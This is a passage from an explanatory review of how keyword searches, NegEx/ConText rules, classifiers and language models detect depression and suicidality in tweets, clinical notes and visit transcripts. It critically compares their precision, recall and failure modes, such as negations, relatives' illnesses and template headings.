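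The paper's abstract gives this as a share of tweets, but a tweet could carry more than one annotation. If annotators used the "no evidence" label at most once per tweet, it applied to about 73% of the tweets, so the error makes little difference. The definition of evidence matters more. Symptoms made up 18% of the annotations, and sources of stress, including trouble at school, housing problems and the weather, made up another 10%. A tweet about a divorce could count as evidence of clinical depression without describing any symptom. The scheme also has no separate category for other people's symptoms, so the 18% doesn't measure how often people wrote about their own.

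The 72% is also not an error rate for the word "depression", because the list includes terms that people often use for other purposes, such as "lost", "alone", "focus*", "kill" and "lame*". Some wildcards also match unrelated words. For example, "die*" matches "diet" and "diesel", and "broke*" matches "broker".

Mowery and colleagues calculated each keyword's precision, counting a match as correct if the tweet had any symptom or stress label. They then grouped the keywords by precision and added up the matches. They did this for the general sample and for the 1,019 tweets by users who had publicly stated a depression diagnosis.

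| Precision of the keyword | Share of matches, general sample (9,549) | Share of matches, users with a stated diagnosis (241) |
|---|---|---|
| **0–19%** | 45.3% | 5.4% |
| **20–39%** | 35.5% | 14.1% |
| **40–59%** | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| **60–79%** | 8.2% | 47.3% |
| **80–100%** | 0.1% | 22.8% |

In the general sample, about 81% of the matches came from keywords with a precision below 40%. "Depress*" did not reach 80%, and the only keywords that did, "inferior", "dishearten" and "restless", had 13 matches between them. Among users with a stated diagnosis, 70% of the matches came from keywords with a precision of at least 60%. Taking the midpoint of each precision band gives a rough overall precision of 27% in the general sample and 64% among these users.

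Mowery and colleagues suggest that the keywords are less ambiguous when the writer has already disclosed a diagnosis. The base rate is another possible explanation. Evidence of depression is almost certainly more common in these users' tweets than in an ordinary feed, so a keyword that is equally ambiguous in both groups, with the same likelihood ratio, would still be more precise among these users.

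The figures for these users are also unreliable. The highest band contains 15 keywords but only 55 matches, an average of fewer than four per keyword, and a keyword that occurs once can only score 0% or 100%. A single annotator labelled these tweets, and if that person knew that the writers had reported a diagnosis, they might have been more likely to read "tired" as a symptom.

### A classifier trained on PHM2017

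Karisani and Agichtein built PHM2017 to test WESPAD, a classifier that uses the surrounding words to separate health reports from everything else. *A Scalable Framework to Detect Personal Health Mentions on Twitter* (Yin, Fabbri and colleagues, 2015) had already addressed this problem across 34 health issues. According to Karisani and Agichtein, training on tweets about just four conditions, including depression, gave an accuracy of 77%. WESPAD was designed to learn from fewer examples.

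WESPAD represents each word with an embedding, a list of 300 numbers, so that words with similar uses have similar lists. It averages the lists of all the words in a tweet to get one point, and a logistic regression estimates the probability that a tweet at that point is a health report. Many points lie in regions where reports and other tweets are mixed together, so WESPAD uses the estimate only when it is close to 0 or 1. For PHM2017, that meant at least 0.8 for a report and at most 0.2 for anything else.

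It also divides the points into three to five regions and treats a clear estimate in each region as a separate piece of evidence. The final classifier can then give the estimate more weight in regions where it was reliable in training. Karisani and Agichtein call this step partitioning.

A plain average gives "the" as much influence as "diagnosed". In the step they call distortion, WESPAD repeats the procedure with a weighted average,

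point = (g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + ...) / (g₁ + g₂ + ...),

where vᵢ is the list of numbers for word i and gᵢ is its information gain, meaning how much knowing whether the word is present reduces uncertainty about the label. A second logistic regression combines all of this with single words, word pairs, grammatical patterns and the user's previous and next tweets.

Karisani and Agichtein trained and tested WESPAD separately for each condition. Every tweet in the depression set contains the word "depression", so WESPAD has to classify them using the rest of the text. The table compares F1 scores. The figures for flagging every tweet are calculated from the label shares.

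| Method | Average F1, six conditions | F1, depression |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag every tweet** | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| **Single words and word pairs** | 0.572 | 0.722 |
| **Convolutional neural network** | 0.673 | 0.768 |
| **WESPAD** | 0.695 | 0.758 |

On average, WESPAD raises F1 from 0.572 with the word features to 0.695. The gain comes from recall, which rises from 46% to 63%, while precision falls from 83% to 80%. For depression the gain is only 0.036, and the convolutional network, a neural network that picks up short word patterns, does slightly better than WESPAD. Depression has far more positive examples than the other conditions, about 485 against 114 for Parkinson's disease, so simpler methods have enough to learn from. A test on flu tweets supports this explanation, because WESPAD's advantage over the word features was largest when Karisani and Agichtein removed most of the positive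 examples from the training data.

None of these scores measures how well the classifier distinguishes a writer's illness from a relative's. Karisani and Agichtein count both self-mentions and other-mentions as positive. This makes sense for tracking a disease in a population, where a grandfather with Alzheimer's disease is a case no matter who tweets about him. It is the wrong target for screening the writer, because even a perfect classifier would flag every tweet about a depressed sister. In PHM2017, about 92% of the flags for depression would still be self-mentions, so this would do little harm, but only about 6% of the flags for Alzheimer's disease would be self-mentions.

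## Clinical notes: symptoms denied, suspected, or belonging to a relative

Clinical notes are written by a clinician about a patient, so "I" refers to the clinician and can't help a program find the patient's own symptoms. Clinicians also record symptoms they asked about and did not find, so that the next reader knows they asked, and they list illnesses in the patient's family. The word "depression" therefore appears in the notes of many patients who have never been depressed.

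Four sets of hand-labelled notes show how common such mentions are for other conditions. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) used respiratory conditions in 90 emergency department reports. *FastContext* (Shi and Hurdle, 2018) and *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) used two shared research collections that cover many kinds of medical condition. *Don't Let Notes Be Misunderstood* (Gkotsis, Velupillai and colleagues, 2016) used sentences containing a word that begins with "suicid", taken from London mental health records.

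| Source of the figures | Mentions | Negated | About someone other than the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman and colleagues | 1,620 | 48% | 0.5% |
| Shi and Hurdle | 16,750 | 22% | 1.3% |
| Kocaman and colleagues | 12,592 | 21% | 1.0% |
| Gkotsis and colleagues | 6,066 | 51.5% | not labelled |

Denials are a far larger problem than relatives' illnesses, which make up about 1% of the mentions, compared with 3% for third-party mentions among tweets about depression. The relatives' share is probably higher for depression in psychiatric notes. The children of parents with major depression are two to five times as likely to have an episode themselves, according to *Identification and Impact Analysis of Family History of Psychiatric Disorder* (2022), so psychiatrists have good reason to ask about the family. In *Clinical Predictors of Familial Depression in Han Chinese Women*, 624 of 1,901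 women with a history of major depression (32.8%) reported that at least one parent, sibling or child had had it too. This figure is based on patients' reports rather than a count of notes.

If a program mistook a mother's depression for the patient's in the records of those 624 women, it would still classify the patient correctly, because she had been depressed as well. The mistake matters in the notes of patients who have no depression on record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of 1,000 notes, 100 record depression in the patient and another 135 mention it only in a relative. A program that flags all 235 has a precision of 43%. If it excludes half of the notes about relatives, its precision rises to 60%, and if it excludes nine in ten, to 88%.

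### Seven ways to mention depression without diagnosing it

The sentences in this table are invented. A keyword search would flag all of them, although none records that the patient has depression now.

| Kind of mention | Example | What it records about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Denial** | "Denies depression, sleeping well." | No depression |
| **Suspicion** | "Tearful throughout, possible depression." | Uncertain |
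| **Past illness** | "Depression after divorce in 2009, resolved." | Earlier depression |
| **Hypothetical** | "Stop the tablets if depression develops." | Nothing yet |
| **Relative's illness** | "Family history: depression (mother)." | A risk factor |
| **Template heading** | "Anxiety/depression:" | Nothing until someone fills it in |
| **Other sense** | "ECG shows 1 mm ST depression." | A finding about the heart |

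In an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, a depression is a stretch where the line dips below its normal level. Surgeons also write about depressed fractures, in which a piece of bone has been pushed inwards. As with tropical depressions, the neighbouring words usually make the meaning clear.

Template headings are harder to handle because they appear in every note written on the same form, whatever the clinician found. Questionnaires pasted into a record cause the same problem. A PHQ-9 contains a depression keyword even if it is blank or the patient answered "not at all" to every question. Such forms are common in psychiatry. In *The Value of Extracting Clinician-Recorded Affect for Advancing Clinical Research on Depression*, annotators found an entry on the patient's mood in 143 of 147 notes, in both templates and free text.

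### NegEx: a trigger word and a window

NegEx, which Wendy Chapman and others introduced in 2001, decides whether a note affirms or negates a condition. It starts from text in which another program has already marked the conditions, and it uses three lists of terms. Trigger terms, such as "no", "denies" and "without", signal a negation. Pseudo-trigger terms, such as "no increase", contain a trigger but don't negate the condition. Termination terms, such as "but", end a negation early. NegEx then searches each sentence for two patterns:

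trigger term, up to five words, condition
condition, up to five words, trigger term

Chapman and colleagues give the example "She denies headache but complains of dizziness." Both symptoms come within five words of "denies", so the five-word window alone would negate both. The termination term "but" limits the negation to the headache.

A fixed window fails on long lists, which are common in psychiatric notes. In the invented sentence "Denies low mood, poor sleep, loss of appetite, fatigue, guilt or depression," six words separate "denies" from "depression", even if NegEx counts each medical phrase, such as "loss of appetite", as one word. Depression therefore falls outside the window, and NegEx treats it as affirmed. According to Gkotsis and colleagues, NegEx detected negation with 77.8% recall and 84.5% precision in its original test, on 1,235 conditions in hospital discharge summaries.

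Parthipan, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting inadequate postoperative pain management in depressed patients*, used NegEx to find depressed patients among people having surgery. These patients' notes also use "depression" for orthopaedic and ECG findings, so after reading 300 notes, they wrote rules to discard such sentences. NegEx then labelled each remaining sentence as affirmed or negated. For example, it should affirm "stress and depression, need to continue medication" and negate "anxiety was situational, currently no symptoms of depression". Each note received the majority label of its sentences, with ties counting as affirmed.

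On 100 hand-labelled notes, this method had a precision of 92% and a recall of 98.7%. But because it relies on a vote, a note with one line reading "major depressive disorder, recurrent" and two lines denying depression today would come out as negated. NegEx also can't check whose depression a sentence describes, so it counts "mother has depression" as affirmed.

The number of patients the method finds is harder to judge than its accuracy. Parthipan and colleagues report 3,663 patients identified from notes and 4,066 from diagnosis codes, with 1,751 in both groups. That makes 5,978 different patients, but their depressed cohort has only 4,306.

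### ConText: negation, timing and experiencer

ConText extends NegEx to two further properties, timing and experiencer (the person who has the condition). Timing can be recent, historical (beginning at least 14 days before the visit) or hypothetical. The experiencer can be the patient or someone else. Every condition defaults to affirmed, recent and patient, and ConText changes a value only if the condition lies within the scope of a relevant trigger term.

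Each property has its own triggers. In the 2007 version, 125 terms signal negation but only 12 signal another experiencer, among them "mother", "father" and "aunt". ConText also drops the five-word window. Most triggers apply until the end of the sentence or the first termination term, so the long list of denied symptoms would no longer cause an error. Termination terms also depend on the property. "But" and "however" end the scope of a negation. "Patient", "who", "his", "her", "presents" and "reports" end the scope of a trigger such as "mother", because they usually mean that the clinician has returned to the patient.

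The invented sentence "Mother has depression but patient denies depression" mentions the condition twice, and both mentions start out labeled as affirmed, recent and belonging to the patient.

ConText finds the experiencer trigger "Mother". The trigger's scope would run to the end of the sentence, but it stops just before the termination term "patient". Only the first "depression" is inside the scope, so ConText changes that mention's experiencer to "other". The negation trigger is "denies". Its scope runs forward and contains only the second "depression", so ConText marks that mention as negated. The sentence has no timing trigger, so both mentions remain recent.

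| | First "depression" | Second "depression" |
|---|---|---|
| **Negation** | affirmed | negated |
| **Timing** | recent | recent |
| **Experiencer** | other | patient |

A program looking for depressed patients can now discard the first mention because it is about the mother and the second because the patient denies it. NegEx would have marked only the second mention as negated and left the first as affirmed.

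Small changes in wording can defeat these rules. In "Lives with mother, who has depression", the termination term "who" ends the scope of "mother" before it reaches "depression", so ConText attributes the depression to the patient. "Mother still struggles with her depression" fails in the same way because of "her". The 2007 version would also label "Family history of depression" as the patient's own recent depression. "Family history" was not an experiencer trigger, and it was a pseudo-trigger for timing, so all three default values would stay in place.

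### How accurate ConText was

Chapman and colleagues compared ConText with one physician's labels on the 90 emergency reports.

| Value to be detected | Found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negated** | 750 of 773 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| **Hypothetical** | 33 of 40 | 82.5% | 94.3% |
| **Historical** | 66 of 98 | 67.4% | 74.2% |
| **Someone other than the patient** | 4 of 8 | 50% | 100% |

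They rate ConText's performance as very good on negation and moderate on experiencer. With only eight cases, even "moderate" is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 22% to 78%. Accuracy would hide the problem, because a program that assigned every condition to the patient would be right 99.5% of the time.

Two of the four cases were missed because "family history" was not among the triggers, and it is easy to add. Another referred to the type of bronchitis "currently being seen in the community". A list of relatives will not catch this case, because it is the clinical equivalent of a general mention.

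Later versions were better at identifying the experiencer, though not consistently. *SIFR annotator*, which describes a tool for French medical text, reports F1 scores of 79.2% to 90.9% for conditions that belong to someone else and 83.7% to 86.3% for negation. Shi and Hurdle compared three programs that implement ConText, giving them growing sets of rules. Their own program improved steadily at detecting other experiencers as they added rules. One of the older programs became clearly worse at it when they replaced its original rules with a set of 409, partly because it ignored whether a trigger should apply to the text after it or before it. The accuracy of a system that uses ConText therefore also depends on the program and its rules.

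### What London records show about denials

Much of the evidence from mental health records concerns suicidality rather than depression. The wording problems are similar but may occur at different rates. Mental health services routinely assess suicide risk, which probably produces more denials than questions about depression do.

The London records come from South London and Maudsley, a large mental health provider. About 111,000 of its 226,000 patients had at least one document with a word beginning with "suicid". Gkotsis and colleagues took 5,000 records at random and extracted the 6,066 sentences that contained such a word. Their annotator marked 3,125 of these (51.5%) as negated, so a keyword search for suicidality would have been wrong slightly more than half the time. A second annotator labelled a fifth of the sentences and agreed on 97.9% of them.

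Agreement was high partly because the task was narrow. The annotators looked only for grammatical negation, so they counted "low risk of suicide" as affirmed, although a clinician might read it as good news. They also ignored whether the sentence was about the patient, a relative or a friend, so the study provides no evidence on experiencer.

Gkotsis and colleagues wanted to replace the word window with grammar. Their method first produces a parse tree, a diagram that divides a sentence into clauses, the clauses into phrases and the phrases into words. It starts at the "suicid" word and works upwards through the tree in four steps:

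1. Remove side clauses that don't contain the word.
2. If the word is inside a subordinate clause, keep that clause and drop the sentence around it.
3. Check whether a negation governs the word from higher up, as when "denies" applies to a whole list.
4. Count the negation words that remain. An odd number means negated, and an even number means affirmed.

In the invented sentence "He did not attend because he felt suicidal", four words separate "not" from "suicidal". A method that applies negation to the next five words would therefore wrongly mark "suicidal" as negated, unless "because" is on its list of words that end a negation. The parse-tree method keeps only the clause "because he felt suicidal", finds no negation in it, and correctly marks the suicidality as affirmed.

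Despite this advantage, the parse-tree method made more errors on the London sentences than pyConTextNLP, a version of ConText. The parse-tree method made 490 errors (91.9% accuracy), while pyConTextNLP made 380 (93.7%) with the standard NegEx word lists. The parse-tree method missed fewer affirmed sentences (159 against 208) but wrongly marked more negated sentences as affirmed (331 against 172). A hospital that wants to miss as few at-risk patients as possible might accept the extra false positives.

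The choice of word list affected accuracy more than the choice of method. When Gkotsis and colleagues gave pyConTextNLP the 15 negation cues they had written for their own method, its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 83.2%. Parsing also worked less well on long sentences, and some "sentences" in the records ran to more than 300 words because the software had failed to split a whole document into sentences.

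### Headings that look like findings

*Identifying Suicide Ideation and Suicidal Attempts in a Psychiatric Clinical Research Database* (Fernandes, Dutta and colleagues, 2018) describes two tools built from the same London records, one for suicidal thoughts and one for suicide attempts. Both searched for any past or present instance in the patient. The tool for attempts was a trained classifier that could use ConText's labels for negation, timing and experiencer.

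In an early check on 100 passages, the tool for detecting suicide attempts found 98.3% of the real attempts, but a third of its flags were wrong. Many errors came from headings such as "Past suicide attempts" and questionnaire items such as "Have you ever attempted suicide?". Neither contains a negation or mentions a relative, so a program that checks only for those would not reject them. Fernandes and colleagues added a filter that removes known headings, stock questions and some negated phrases, and precision rose from 66.7% to 82.8%.

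The higher figure is still less impressive than it looks, because 388 of the 500 passages in the final test described a real attempt. A program that flagged all 500 would have had a precision of 78%. The attempts tool flagged 460 and correctly cleared only 33 of the 112 passages that didn't describe a real attempt. Its likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so a flag is very weak evidence of a real attempt.

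The tool for suicidal thoughts was simpler and more discriminating. It searched for sentences that contained both "suicid" and "ideat", as in "suicidal ideation", and used two lists of negating terms to rule some out. Its precision was 91.7%, its recall was 87.8% and its likelihood ratio was about 7. It can't find suicidal thoughts described in other words, and its recall doesn't account for those misses because every test passage contained the phrase.

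### Why only 30% of flagged pregnant women were confirmed

A program can label each mention fairly well and still be wrong about most of the patients it flags. Zhong, Karlson and colleagues (2018), in *Screening pregnant women for suicidal behavior in electronic medical records*, found this in records from Boston-area hospitals. They looked at 5,282 women with no diagnosis code for suicidal behaviour, a category that included suicidal thoughts. For 1,120 of them, a word search found related terms in notes written during pregnancy or in the six weeks after it.

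Zhong and colleagues then ran cTAKES, a widely used program for clinical text, which labelled each mention by whether it was negated, when it applied and whom it was about. They flagged a woman if at least a quarter of the mentions in her notes were affirmed, current and about herself, which left 486 women. One of the researchers read the notes of 100 of them and confirmed suicidal behaviour in 30.

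The context labels did help, roughly doubling the precision of the word search while losing few cases. In a sample of 100 women whom the labels had ruled out, the reviewer confirmed one case. Extrapolating from both samples gives about 152 true cases among the 1,120 women, so the word search alone would have had a precision of about 14%. These estimates are very rough because they rely on a single missed case. Diagnosis codes were much more precise. In a sample of 50 women flagged by code, the reviewer confirmed 76%.

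Most of the false positives occurred because the NegEx component of cTAKES failed to recognise a negation that follows a colon. Clinicians at these hospitals often wrote "suicidal behavior: none" or "suicidal behavior: denied", so NegEx treated many denials as affirmed mentions. The 25% rule made this worse, because a woman with three correctly negated mentions and one misread denial would meet it.

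The other causes closely match the kinds of misleading mention listed earlier. cTAKES treated a suicide attempt from 1996 as current and attributed a father's threats of suicide to his pregnant daughter. It counted the section title "Suicidal Behavior Hx of Suicidal Behavior:" as a finding ("Hx" is short for "history"). It also marked suicidal thought as present in a plan to change a patient's medicine if she developed side effects "such as lethargy/depression/irritability/suicidal thought". A search for depression would have made the same mistake with that sentence.

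Zhong and colleagues meant this as a first filter that would miss as few women as possible, and they consider a precision of 30% tolerable for that purpose. The filter would be a poor basis for deciding which women to contact. The figures are also for suicidality in one hospital network, and a search for depression would have a different base rate and different note templates.

### A depression pipeline from 2026

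For the Belgian MOOD project, Zeeuws, Bernagie and colleagues (2026), in *Real‑World Clinical Characterization of Major Depressive Disorder and Treatment‑Resistant Depression*, processed 56,396 records from two hospitals to describe 1,147 adults with major depression. Transformer models find symptoms, diagnoses and medicines in the Dutch notes. Another model labels each mention for negation, timing and family context, so that the software can separate a current illness from "history of depression" or "family history of bipolar disorder". The software then translates the terms into standard medical codes, and manually written rules correct recurring errors, such as including text from non-clinical sections or giving a mention a "historical" label that conflicts with its date.

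Zeeuws and colleagues compared the output with clinicians' labels before and after they applied the rules.

| Concept | Recall before the rules | Recall after the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Major depressive disorder** | 10% | 95% |
| **Suicidal mentions** | 35.4% | 95.8% |
| **Depressed mood** | 39.3% | 95.2% |
| **Anxiety** | 42.4% | 93.9% |

The 10% figure is surprising for a diagnosis that clinicians write down explicitly. Zeeuws and colleagues attribute such misses to the varied wording of psychiatric notes. After the rules were applied, precision averaged 96.6% across all concepts and ranged from 66.7% to 100%.

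These results may overstate how well the system would perform at a new hospital. Zeeuws and colleagues used errors found during testing to refine the rules and then tested again, and they describe their approach as continuous refinement without fixed divisions between training and test data. Some of them work for LynxCare, a clinical informatics company, or for Johnson & Johnson, which sells a drug for treatment-resistant depression. The main text reports no separate score for family context, so MOOD shows that a current system for depression includes this label, but not how often the label is right.

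### Language models on the same labels

ConText has long been in use. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (2024) describes it as widely adopted and reports no clear evidence that statistical methods, including neural networks, outperform it. In 2025, Kocaman and colleagues reported results that favour trained models. They used a standard test set from 2010 in which annotators had labelled each condition as present, absent, possible, hypothetical, conditional or associated with someone else. Their example of the last label is "family history of depression". The table gives the scores for two of the labels, with 1 as a perfect score.

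| Method | Absent | Someone else |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned** | 0.975 | 0.943 |
| **BioBERT, fine-tuned** | 0.972 | 0.913 |
| **Handwritten rules similar to ConText** | 0.929 | 0.835 |
| **NegEx** | 0.897 | – |
| **GPT-4o, prompted** | 0.891 | 0.805 |
| **Amazon Comprehend Medical** | 0.788 | 0.737 |

GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024, did worse than the handwritten rules on both labels. The small Llama model did best, after training on notes from the same collection as the test. Hospitals that can label their own notes can benefit from this kind of training, but a model trained this way may score lower on notes from elsewhere.

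The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-4o received a version of the notes in which software had disguised medical terms as well as personal details. The terms of use prohibit sending the original notes to an outside service. The "someone else" label had only 131 cases, so a gap of 0.03 is only a few mentions. Kocaman and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, which sells several of the methods they tested.

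Newer models have been tested on a harder task, using these distinctions to answer questions about a whole record. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) tests six models on 400 questions about 43 hospital patients, with answers that depend on negation, uncertainty, timing or family history. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 59.2% when its prompt contained all of a patient's notes. Stinard also built a system that selects relevant facts and labels each one, for example as "absent" or "family history". Adding the labels to the selected facts did not improve the overall score, which went from 50.0% to 46.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The labels improved answers about negation by 22.7 points but made answers about past conditions and the order of events worse. The score rose to 60.2% when the system also chose which facts to retrieve based on the type of question.

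All of these percentages come from an automatic keyword check of the answers, which agreed with a physician's judgement only 54% of the time. In a blind comparison on 50 questions, two outside physicians both accepted 46% of the full system's answers and 24% of those the model gave without any notes. Stinard designed the questions, built the system and founded a company that may use it. The test is not about depression, and its scores combine reading errors with retrieval errors.

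Software had produced most of the reference answers by labelling the notes automatically. Stinard audited 120 questions and found that 56% of the reference answers were defective, mainly because of the phrase "history of". The software treated "history of CHF" (congestive heart failure) as an illness that was over, but clinicians use the phrase for a chronic condition that the patient still has. "History of depression" could be misread in the same way. In eight other questions, the reference answer took a relative's disease from the family history section and attributed it to the patient, so a model that read the note correctly would be marked wrong.

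## Depression expressed without the word

Many people describe depression without using a depression keyword; 27% of the depressed tweets from Shao and colleagues contained none. Developers have tried to find such text with longer word lists, with features of style such as how often a person writes "I", and with language models that estimate each symptom. Longer lists flag too many people who aren't depressed, and the differences in style are too small to identify individuals. Language models do better but are much less accurate about symptoms the writer never mentions.

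### The forms it takes

The sentences in this table are invented. Those in the second column suggest depression without using a keyword. The third column gives a word or phrase a developer might add to the keyword list to catch each sentence, and the fourth gives a harmless sentence that the longer list would then flag.

| Form | Missed by a keyword list | Possible addition | New false positive |
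|---|---|---|---|
| **Symptom told as an event** | "It was dark again when I got up, and I only got up to feed the cat." | "got up" | "Got up at five to see the sunrise." |
| **Hopelessness** | "No point booking anything for next year." | "no point" | "No point queuing, they sell tickets online." |
| **Self-blame** | "The kids would be better off with any other mother." | "better off" | "You're better off taking the bus." |
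| **Metaphor** | "Every week I sink a bit further." | "sink" | "The kitchen sink is blocked again." |
| **Style** | "I said I'd go and I didn't, and I knew I wouldn't." | "I" | "I passed! I can't believe I passed!" |

A word list fails here because no single word carries the meaning. "Cat", "dark" and "got up" are ordinary words, and only the whole sentence suggests someone who can't face the day. Listing phrases helps a little, but people can describe the same symptom in many ways. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples "I don't like doing things anymore" and "I don't see the point of getting out of the bed anymore", which both express loss of interest but share few words.

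Even a careful reader can be unsure. Someone who gets up after dark may be depressed, but may also have flu or work nights.

### What happens when the list grows

*Psychologist in a Pocket* (Cheng, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) presents one of the largest lists, built for a phone app to screen Filipino students. The researchers collected words from discussions with 76 students, interviews with five professionals and 18 existing questionnaires. They then asked students how they would abbreviate or misspell each word. The test version has 1,498 main keywords, 8,911 derived forms and 783,140 spelling variants.

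A list this long can cover unusual spellings, but it also contains everyday words such as "tired". Eight experts checked that the keywords were in the right symptom categories, which doesn't show whether a word distinguishes depressed people from others. Mentions of low energy barely distinguished them in the tweet data from Shao and colleagues.

Emotion words have the same problem. According to *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics*, about 34% of Facebook status updates contain negative emotional language. If 5% of updates expressed depression and a list of negative emotion words caught all of them, no more than 15% of the updates it flagged would express depression. The real figure would be lower because the list would miss sentences with no emotion words, such as the one about feeding the cat.

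A language model can replace a word list as the broad first filter. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) uses Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with instructions to accept tweets about the author's own symptoms even if they are "mild, casual, joking, indirect, implied", and to answer yes when in doubt. The model is also told that a later step removes false alarms. Such a filter can catch sentences that no word list would, but the later step still has to separate the jokes from the symptoms.

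### Symptoms the writer states and symptoms the model guesses

Ganesan and colleagues tested how well language models estimate symptoms that a text doesn't mention. They published results for GPT-4 in November 2024 and added GPT-5 in October 2025. The GPT-4 version they tested dates from 2023, so its scores don't represent current models.

They used essays by 955 adults in the US and UK. Each participant wrote at least a paragraph about whether they had been depressed over the last two weeks, and also filled in the PHQ-9. GPT-4 then worked through each essay in three steps:

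1. Find the PHQ-9 symptoms that the essay clearly states, quote the evidence and score each from 0 to 3.
2. Estimate a score for each remaining symptom, based on the scores from the first step.
3. Add up all nine scores.

The table shows the correlation between the models' scores and the participants' answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

| Symptom | Essays that state it, according to GPT-4 | GPT-4, stated | GPT-4, unstated | GPT-5, stated | GPT-5, unstated |
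|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low mood** | 96% | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| **Loss of pleasure** | 54% | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| **Fatigue** | 25% | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| **Suicidal thoughts** | 6% | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| **Average of all nine** | 26% | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

For low mood, loss of pleasure and suicidal thoughts, GPT-4's correlation was at least 0.25 higher when the essay stated the symptom. On average, GPT-5 scored stated symptoms about as well as GPT-4 did, but it did worse on unstated ones.

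When an essay doesn't mention a symptom, the model infers it from what usually accompanies the problems the essay does describe. One writer felt overwhelmed and was avoiding people, but wrote nothing about food. GPT-4 still gave a score of 1 for appetite, on the grounds that "stress often affects eating habits". This is a reasonable guess about stressed people in general, but it contains no information about this writer's appetite.

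The guess fails most badly for suicidal thoughts. On the questionnaire, about 40% of participants reported at least occasional thoughts of death or self-harm. GPT-4 found the subject in fewer than 6% of the essays, so at least 86% of these participants wrote nothing that it identified as a statement about suicide. For GPT-5, which found the subject in 13% of the essays, that share is at least two thirds.

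GPT-4 decided which symptoms counted as "stated", and no keyword was required. In one example, it classified "I feel overwhelmed" as a statement of low mood. The experiment therefore compares symptoms expressed in the text, in any words, with symptoms that are not. Some of the correlations are also based on few essays. Low mood was unstated in only about 34 essays, so the 95% interval for the 0.44 correlation runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.68.

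A more capable model might not improve the scores for unstated symptoms much. Two psychology experts scored 209 of the same essays. Their scores for suicidal thoughts correlated at 0.30 with the participants' answers, almost the same as GPT-4's 0.31 on those essays. The experts probably did no better because the essays left the information out.

### What patients reveal in a routine doctor's visit

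The participants in that experiment had been asked about depression. Most patients see a family doctor about something else, so their conversations are a harder test. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, used recordings of 1,108 visits to 12 clinics near Seattle between 2002 and 2006. They counted the 253 patients (22.8%) who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 as depressed.

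Software transcribed the recordings and separated the speakers. One detector was GPT-OSS 120B, an open language model, prompted to act as an experienced psychiatrist and estimate the risk of depression. Another used LIWC, a program that calculates the share of a text's words in categories such as pronouns or sadness. A logistic regression turned those shares into a decision.

In the table, AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random depressed patient a higher score than a random patient who isn't depressed, so guessing gets 0.5.

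| Detector | Speech used | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag every patient** | none | 0.50 | 23% | 100% |
| **LIWC categories** | patient only | 0.56 | 30% | 75% |
| **LIWC categories** | patient and clinic staff | 0.74 | 45% | 68% |
| **GPT-OSS 120B** | patient only | 0.74 | 44% | 60% |
| **GPT-OSS 120B** | patient and clinic staff | 0.77 | 40% | 74% |

Given the whole conversation, GPT-OSS identified about three quarters of the depressed patients, and 40% of the patients it flagged were depressed. These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. Chen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which doctors in routine practice identified about half of depressed patients, and 42% of the patients they flagged were depressed. GPT-OSS might therefore find patients whom doctors overlook, but its figures are somewhat inflated because Chen and colleagues chose its cutoff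 using the same patients.

Depressed patients' language differed only slightly from other patients'. "I" and similar words made up 6.9% of the depressed patients' speech and 6.5% of the other patients'. In the conversations as a whole, sadness words made up 0.06% of the words when the patient was depressed and 0.02% when not. For visits of average length, that is one or two sadness words per visit with a depressed patient and about one in every two visits with other patients.

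These small differences explain why LIWC did little better than chance on patients' speech alone. Its score rose sharply with the staff's words added, even though it did even worse on the staff's words alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two speakers' signals add to each other, and they found that staff, too, said "I" slightly more often with depressed patients.

The experiment doesn't measure implicit expression on its own, because nobody removed the keywords. Words about mental health were among the strongest signs of depression in the LIWC model, so some of its success may come from visits in which someone named the problem. Transcription errors, on the other hand, may have lowered its performance. The software's word error rate was 45% on 92 visits with a manual transcript, though Chen and colleagues think this figure overstates the problem.

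### Whether style can fill the gap

Style markers are appealing because people don't choose their pronouns deliberately. Someone who hides their depression might still write "I" more often. It is well established that depressed people use "I" more on average, but screening depends on how much their usage overlaps with that of people who aren't depressed.

In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 766 people with their scores on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the item on suicidal thoughts. The 195 people who scored 10 or more used 30.8 first-person singular words per thousand, while the others used 25.3. The higher-scoring group also used more absolutist words, such as "always" and "never".

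People with high symptoms use first-person words more than people with low symptoms, by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If the rates in both groups follow a bell curve, a random person with high symptoms uses "I" more often than a random person with low symptoms only 58% of the time. Sehgal and colleagues did little better with a classifier that used all the LIWC categories. It had an AUROC of 0.59, a recall of 49% and a precision of 34%, compared with a precision of 25% from flagging everyone. They conclude that the classifier is too weak for screening.

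A person's topic can affect their writing style more than depression does. In *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026) randomly assigned 457 students to write for three minutes about the saddest or happiest experience they could think of. The students also completed a questionnaire on depressive symptoms.

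| Correlation with depressive symptoms | Sad stories | Happy stories |
|---|---|---|
| **Use of "I"** | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| **Negative tone** | 0.17 | 0.03 |

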